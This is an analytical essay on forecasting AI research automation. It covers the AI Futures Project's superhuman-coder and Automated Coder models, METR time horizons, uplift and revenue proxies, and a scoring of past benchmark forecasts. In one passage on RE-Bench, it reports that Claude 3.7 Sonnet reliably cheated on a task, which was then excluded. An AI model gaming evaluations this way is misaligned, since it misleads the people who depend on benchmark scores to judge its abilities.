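The group's 2025 scenario came with a forecast of when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as a system that could use 5% of the company's computing power to run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers. Each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The system wouldn't have to decide what to research. The group later adopted a similar but somewhat easier milestone, the Automated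 Coder.

The first method extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Its main inputs are median estimates, most with wide ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon needed | 10 working years | 1.5 working months |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that each doubling is faster than the last | 45% | 40% |
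| Extra time to make the agents fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

Lifland thought agents would need to handle six-month tasks in real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's suite because the suite leaves out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR's testers are slower than people who already know the code. His 80% interval for the figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. His median forecast with this method was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

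The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's suite of seven small research-engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of them, one because agents could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation of the other five as an average normalised score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human would get with eight hours per task. The best model at the time scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

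An agent at that level would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so they listed the gaps that would remain. They ordered the gaps so that each milestone included all the earlier ones, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
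| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long projects at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
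| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only rough totals. Most of the estimates have a long upper tail, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians.

Some of the estimates for work without feedback rested on little data. Lifland multiplied three guesses, with help from the language model o3-mini, and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic relied partly on METR's messiness scores. For tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messier tasks in December 2024 was one that models had exceeded on cleaner tasks seven months earlier. FutureSearch estimated more than 18 months. One reason for its caution was that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times.

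The calendar time is shorter than the sum because AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress and computing power grows as before, overall progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. If the pace rises smoothly from 1.1 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate as the gaps close, 42.5 months of progress take about 20 calendar months. With saturation at the end of 2026, a superhuman coder would then arrive in August 2028. Lifland's full simulation gave December 2028, and FutureSearch's gave 2032.

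Each forecaster also gave a final date that allowed for factors outside the models. Lifland's was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates can put the median after the most likely year.

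### Doublings that keep getting faster

A common criticism of the first method is that the date comes mostly from the assumption that doublings speed up. In the 2025 version, each doubling in an accelerating run took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

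The table applies the formula starting in March 2025 and leaves out the other adjustments. With *d* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so in this calculation the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and reaches every threshold before then.

| Time horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 working months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
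| 10 working years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 working years | November 2033 | August 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, raising the threshold 120-fold delays the forecast date by only four months. The starting point also has little effect, since the date for the ten-year threshold would be only about four months later if agents in early 2025 had managed tasks of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

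Lifland replied that someone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a lower chance of acceleration, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. METR's data also gave some support for acceleration, since the doubling time was about 3.5 months from 2024, compared with seven months over the whole period since 2019. But the faster figure came from few models, and it isn't clear that what is easy for people will be easy for AI systems.

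Lifland and Jurkovic also discuss whether the horizon could ever become infinite. METR scores agents on whether they succeed at a task rather than on whether they beat people. A system that outperforms people at every task length would therefore still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer.

In May 2025, Lifland revised both methods after feedback from a critic, Peter Johnson. In response to sound criticism about acceleration, he made its probability start at 25% and rise as the horizon grew. This moved the first method's median five months later and the second's one month earlier. He also modeled diminishing returns to research effort more carefully, which added 13 months to the first method and eight to the second, although this part of the model had attracted less attention. After all the changes, the medians were February 2029 and March 2030, 18 and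 15 months later than in April.

The other main criticism, which Naam shares, is that METR's easily scored tasks are not a representative sample of research work. The two methods address this differently, which explains much of the 16-month difference between Lifland's original medians. In the first method, he raised the threshold twentyfold, from six months to ten years. This adds 19 months on a steady trend but less than five on the accelerating curve. In the second method, he added separate time allowances for the missing abilities. Excluding those for month-long projects and for cost and speed, the allowances total 17.6 months at the 2024 pace. The two methods therefore allow about the same time for the missing abilities unless doublings accelerate, which removes most of the first method's allowance.

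Lifland gave the second method much more weight because it makes the gaps explicit. That is a good reason, but he and Jurkovic had far better data for the time horizon, cost and speed than for the other gaps. The method still depends on METR's trend, which determines most of the largest gap.

### Uplift and revenue

The group's next model, published in December 2025, forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive using only METR's time horizons. By August 2026 its creators thought this approach had two serious weaknesses. They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed strongly about acceleration. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added coding uplift and revenue as alternative proxies.

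The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed that AI provides. If that quantity doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)),

where *U* is today's uplift and *U*\* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. His wait was 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months, which gave May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

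| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 months | December 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The threshold of 32 is the median in the group's full model. Kokotajlo chose 20 because the full model doesn't account for AI systems doing coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Thresholds of 10 and 100 give forecasts only 17 months apart. Estimates of present uplift affect the forecast more, and the table's range from 1.04 to 4 comes from evidence Kokotajlo considered.

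The low estimates of uplift, 1.04 to 1.2, come from a METR study. METR thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The high estimate, 4, is the average answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. His own figure of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but it is a judgement, and small errors at the low end have large effects. Measured by doublings of the gain above 1, an uplift of 1.04 is nearly nine doublings away from 20, and 1.2 is less than seven.

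The doubling time also depends partly on judgement. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for the later model being unusually good, which gave 3.5 months, and then lengthened this to five, partly in deference to other forecasters' opinions. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable. According to the AI Futures Project, the first figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean. If the first figure should have been 1.5, the surveys would imply a doubling time of 2.7 months instead of two.

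In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. The effect is small while an Automated Coder is still far away, so the assumption about acceleration matters much less than it does for time horizons. This and the clearer threshold are two reasons the group came to prefer uplift.

For the revenue method, the group fits an exponential curve relating the leading company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses what the company's revenue would be when it achieves an Automated Coder. Linking revenue to capability instead of time lets the model allow for slower growth in data centres, or for AI speeding up its own development. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than uplift.

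Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group used a median rate of five- to sevenfold because growth was likely to slow. At sixfold growth, each tenfold increase in the revenue threshold adds 15 months to the forecast. A tenfold change in the uplift threshold adds about the same, but the right revenue threshold is probably harder to guess.

All three authors then adjusted the combined results. Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder were still far apart.

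| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo changed the model's output least, moving it one month earlier. Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and data shortages. In April 2025, a similar adjustment had moved his second method's forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

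Kokotajlo's one-month change came from another check, which compares actual progress with the 2025 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### The November 2026 update

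Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

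The biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which found progress 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. By these figures, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. By Amdahl's law, each employee must also become much more than 1.7 times as productive for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

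The group then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways.

| Approach | Forecast | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent pace of progress to the research taste needed | July or September 2027 | Recent capability trend |
| Extend reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates |
| Extend the share of research done at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own work |
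| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The index, and staff estimates for the later date |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that software improvements alone can sustain rapid acceleration |
| Keep only runs of the August model that match METR's finding | February 2027 | METR's study and the August model |

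In the last approach, the group ran many simulated futures and discarded those in which AI wasn't speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI systems already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September, which partly explains the early date. The two tests of research judgement described earlier give conflicting results on whether AI systems are that good. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because many of the runs that passed the first filter had been accelerating too steeply.

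Filtering is risky when so few runs pass. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought that a rival model would have given it 20%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence in the original should fall to

0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 64%.

The surviving runs still come from a model that has just become less credible. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but didn't reach strong conclusions.

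METR's estimate may also be wrong. Its plausible range is 1.3 to 3. AI's own speed-up would be 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end, and filtering on either value would keep a very different set of runs.

A rough estimate from the published dates is that a little over a third of Kokotajlo's change came from new data on the old proxy and the rest from switching to a new one. His old median was around the end of 2028. The November extrapolation of labour uplift, the approach closest to his preferred method in August, gives mid-2028 with newer survey results, about six months earlier. Using the recent pace of progress instead gives July or September 2027, about another 10 months earlier.

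This division probably understates the effect of the new data. The August model included AI speeding up its own development, but the November extrapolation of labour uplift didn't. METR's measurement was also new, so using the recent pace of progress required new evidence as well as a decision to give it weight. For Lifland, whose old median was about 2030, the same calculation attributes roughly two years to the new data and one to the change of proxy. Some of those two years may be the extra time he had added by hand in August.

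Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks much of the evidence was available before METR's report.

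The earlier figures support him on this last point. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report. Its next estimate was 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, AI's own speed-up went from 1.4 to 1.56 to 1.72. Someone who accepted the first figure had less reason to change their view much in November. METR added outside confirmation and an estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who takes fast scenarios very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs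 far more and better evidence.

### Comparing proxies on one milestone

Comparing forecasts like these requires a common milestone with stated conditions. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder and the group's November dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher all fall around 2027, but the second milestone is considerably harder. The conditions have also changed. Before August, some of the group's forecasters assumed that progress would be as fast as technically possible, while the project's published material implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns. Part of the difference between an early forecast and a late one may therefore come from different milestones or conditions.

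The next step is to convert every proxy to that milestone. For example, Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder. The table shows the values other proxies would reach by then if their trends held. The starting value for revenue is invented.

| Proxy | Starting value | Growth | Value in May 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding uplift | 2 in August 2026 | Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 20 |
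| 50% time horizon | 12 hours in February 2026 | Doubles every 4 months | About 1,300 hours |
| Annual revenue | $50 billion in August 2026 | Sixfold a year | About $1.2 trillion |

A time horizon of 1,300 hours is about eight working months, but Lifland's 2025 threshold was ten working years. At four months per doubling, the horizon at 50% success would reach that threshold 16 months later, in September 2029. Lifland required 80% success, which would take longer. This conflicts with the uplift date, so either ten years is too high, the horizon will double about every two and a half months, or uplift won't reach 20 by the forecast date. Running the same model again can't resolve this, but measuring uplift among engineers whose agents have known time horizons would help.

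Agreement between proxies needs as much scrutiny as disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue "independently" gave basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, which reduces one source of bias. But he guessed the inputs for all three methods himself, and all three used the same model's projections of growth in computing power and research labour. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen values that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

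A small formula shows how much this matters. If three forecasts each have a typical error of σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has an error of

σ × √((1 + 2ρ)/3).

With σ = 12 months and independent errors, the average of the three forecasts is off by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is off by about 11 months, so the second and third forecasts add very little. Nobody knows the correlation between the August methods, but they share enough that it is probably well above zero.

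The November approaches overlap even more. If the capabilities index overstates recent progress, the extrapolation from the recent pace, the uplift per point and the filtered model all give dates that are too early. If staff exaggerate their productivity, so do the labour extrapolation and one version of the uplift per point. Most of the new data in both cases comes from Anthropic, and Davidson's model assumes the feedback loop that much of the disagreement is about. Six forecasts that fall in 2027 and 2028 are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent studies would be.

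OpenAI's records of real work offer a more independent comparison because they come from another company and don't rely on staff surveys or the index. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 hours in October 2026. Lifland's original threshold for real work was six months, or about 1,000 hours. Reaching it would take 8.7 more doublings, which at the 4.6 months per doubling calculated earlier would last until February 2030. Requiring 80% success moves the date to about November 2030. This calculation considers only the length of coding work, assumes a steady doubling pace, and leaves out research taste. Even so, its date for something like an Automated Coder is years later than the group's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The difference depends mainly on whether doublings will speed up, and on whether success on OpenAI's internal tasks or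 scores on Anthropic's index better represent the ability to do research.

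## How forecasts on proxy tasks have turned out

The date when AI will automate research will stay in dispute until it happens, but the target dates of many forecasts about proxy tasks have already passed. These forecasts can be checked in two ways. A score check compares the predicted value of a proxy with the value it reached. A milestone check tests whether reaching the predicted value brought the research automation it was supposed to signal. Most of the available evidence comes from score checks.

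### A statistical forecast from February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how the best agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. They first compared six methods, each of which uses either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The two simplest methods predict the benchmark score directly from that input by fitting an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict one of two general measures of capability, then convert it into a benchmark score. The first measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The second is PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

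For a forecast that goes from release date to Elo rating to score, the first step is a straight line,

rating = *a* + *b* × (release date).

The second step is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the rating in place of capability.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to models that held the record when they came out, because they wanted to predict how well the best available model would perform. They fitted the curve to all models.

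To test the methods, they sorted 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for record-holding models, in percentage points.

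| Route to the score | From computing power | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date via PC-1 worked best, but it needs results on many benchmarks, which weren't available for every leading model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release date and Elo.

The test was easier than the real forecast in two ways. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, while the forecast looked almost a year ahead. The six test benchmarks didn't involve agents, and a chatbot's popularity is an imperfect guide to how well it works as an agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical popularity ratings (1285 and 1284), but with the same simple software they solved 21% and 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

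The software a model runs in makes a large difference to its score, so the forecast has two versions. In the low version, every model runs in the same simple software, with at most 50 messages per task. The high version adds the best results from public leaderboards, where developers tune the software for the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, tuning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62%. The last column of the next table gives Epoch AI's figures for the best scores at the end of 2025.

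| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best public software | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

Only the high forecasts can fairly be compared with the best scores. They were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Based on when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best agents would reach 90%, agents were roughly three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified and six months ahead on Cybench. This is a respectable result for a forecast made 11 months in advance from data that mostly predate reasoning models.

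The low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench can't be cleanly compared with results, because developers don't usually report how a new model scores when run with deliberately simple software. The RE-Bench comparison is also unclear. The forecast of 0.73 relied on runs in which METR had made little effort to get the most out of the models, while the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Scoring zero on the other two would still give an average of 5 × 1.13/7 = 0.81, so the forecast was probably too low, but better software may explain part of the difference. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the actual date was likely to fall inside it.

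The fitted curve's errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench closely match those in the AI Digest survey, whose median forecasts were 88% and 62%. The curve doesn't take a benchmark's fame into account, so the respondents' errors may not have come from their beliefs about fame. But the attention a benchmark gets can still affect the data used to fit the curve. By early 2025, few people had worked on getting high Cybench scores, and the best public results were only a little above those from simple software. Extending that trend assumes that few people will ever work on getting high scores.

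### People's forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, most of whom found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad consequences. The respondents were therefore much more inclined than researchers in general to expect fast progress.

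On RE-Bench, respondents' median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, but that result covered only five of the seven tasks. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 0.5 on the other two, its overall score would have been 0.95, much closer to the estimate of 0.933 in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), which covered all seven tasks but drew only 16 forecasters. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if they had been tested. Some respondents gave forecasts above 1.82, the average of the highest scores METR thought possible on each task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that RE-Bench was one of the worst questions for the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, because he expected faster progress.

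Respondents did worse on measures of AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, so a correct starting point would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

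Errors in dollars and benchmark points can't be compared directly, but the survey also collected 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. They contained it 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. Fewer than 40% of respondents gave usable intervals, so these figures may describe only the more careful respondents. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world measures partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

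Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (which includes the ability to self-improve) and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three decisions by one company are a very small sample.

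### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

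The experts were too pessimistic, but probably by less than the error of several years suggests. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's post, four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that AI systems had already solved.

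The panel also underestimated time horizons. The survey ran in April and May 2026. When it opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend but is much slower than the recent one. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview, so the experts' date would require progress to slow sharply.

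Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake and has explained it in more detail. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In March she replaced her forecast with a guess of over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

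Cotra's January forecast started from five hours and used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. She later calculated what the forecast would have been with other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 212 days | 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | 54 hours |

Cotra also noticed that she should have counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November instead of from January, which would raise the three results to about 19, 53 and 68 hours. She now thinks the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven. The revised guess of 100 hours is roughly the result of starting at 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.5 months.

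Press reports of METR's November update describe tasks that take a working week. If that length is a 50% horizon, the January forecast was too low. The March guess could still turn out too high, because reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings. The AI Futures Project also found early in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasts of slow economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now,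 and there hasn't been one.

Mathematics produced the largest surprises. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best model had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

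He attributes his early errors to two causes. He wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who expects the next step after 10% to be 12% will forecast progress that is much too slow, at least until scores approach the ceiling.

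| Proxy and deadline | Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 66% | 82% | Too low |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 0.73 | 1.13 on five tasks | Probably too low |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 on five tasks | Unclear |
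| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Institute's experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
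| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Institute's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Almost certainly too low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, in January | 24 hours | 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |

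### Problems with the scores

All the forecasts for 2026 in the table look too low, while the earlier ones missed in both directions. Some of this difference comes from scoring the 2026 forecasts before their deadline. If someone predicts a horizon of 3.4 hours for December, a result in June can prove the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until December. Any review written before the deadline will therefore find mostly underestimates. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but he can't yet count it as a miss.

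Changes to the tasks cause errors in either direction. An update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about 10% depend on live web data, so the 24.5% that forecasters started from and the final 72.6% weren't measured on quite the same test. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems, which is presumably why Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025 and the Institute gives 33%. METR's horizon for a single model can also change. METR published a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected a bug less than two weeks later and reduced it to 12.

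Once a benchmark saturates, a forecast of its score can look accurate even if the timing was wrong. Todd's prediction of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 will probably be within a few points of the final score, although models reached that level more than three years early. When a benchmark is near its ceiling, the error in the forecast date is more informative than the error in the score.

The table also contains fewer independent results than it appears to. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. If the same were true of forecasting errors, five equally correlated benchmarks would provide about as much information as 1.25 independent ones (1/0.8). Forecasting errors are probably less correlated than that, since the errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench had opposite signs. But a single development,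 such as the success of reasoning models, can make a whole year of forecasts too low.

### Whether automated research followed

The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts hasn't shown whose dates for powerful AI are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people with later dates, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Epoch AI explains that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still give a late date because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. It sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

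A milestone check requires a level of performance on a proxy task that people treated as a sign of automated research, and a record of what happened after models reached it. Four results come closest to meeting both requirements.

| Result | Reason to expect automation | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench score above 1, late 2025 | METR built the tasks to resemble research engineering | In 2026, agents did the engineering for two research papers, but experts rejected both |
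| SWE-bench Verified above 80%, late 2025 | Programming takes up much of a researcher's week | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, with people still directing the research |
| FrontierMath at 94%, September 2026 | Research needs deep technical reasoning | AI solved many open problems in mathematics, but AI research still needed people |
| Time horizon of about a working week, November 2026 | One researcher had named 40 hours as a sign to watch for | Models still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful |

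None of these results brought full automation, though the last two are too recent for a fair test. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, lists machine-learning research among the areas the company monitors for severe risk, and Gemini 3 Pro scored above METR's reference solutions on five RE-Bench tasks. Google reported further gains in this area for the next version but called that model too inconsistent to meet the company's threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, an article in the newsletter thezvi.

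One participant in the pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute had expected developers to train models for RE-Bench, perhaps unintentionally, and the resulting skills not to transfer broadly. Lifland and Jurkovic treated RE-Bench as a starting point and listed further obstacles that they expected to take years to overcome, so the lack of automation a year later is not evidence against their method.

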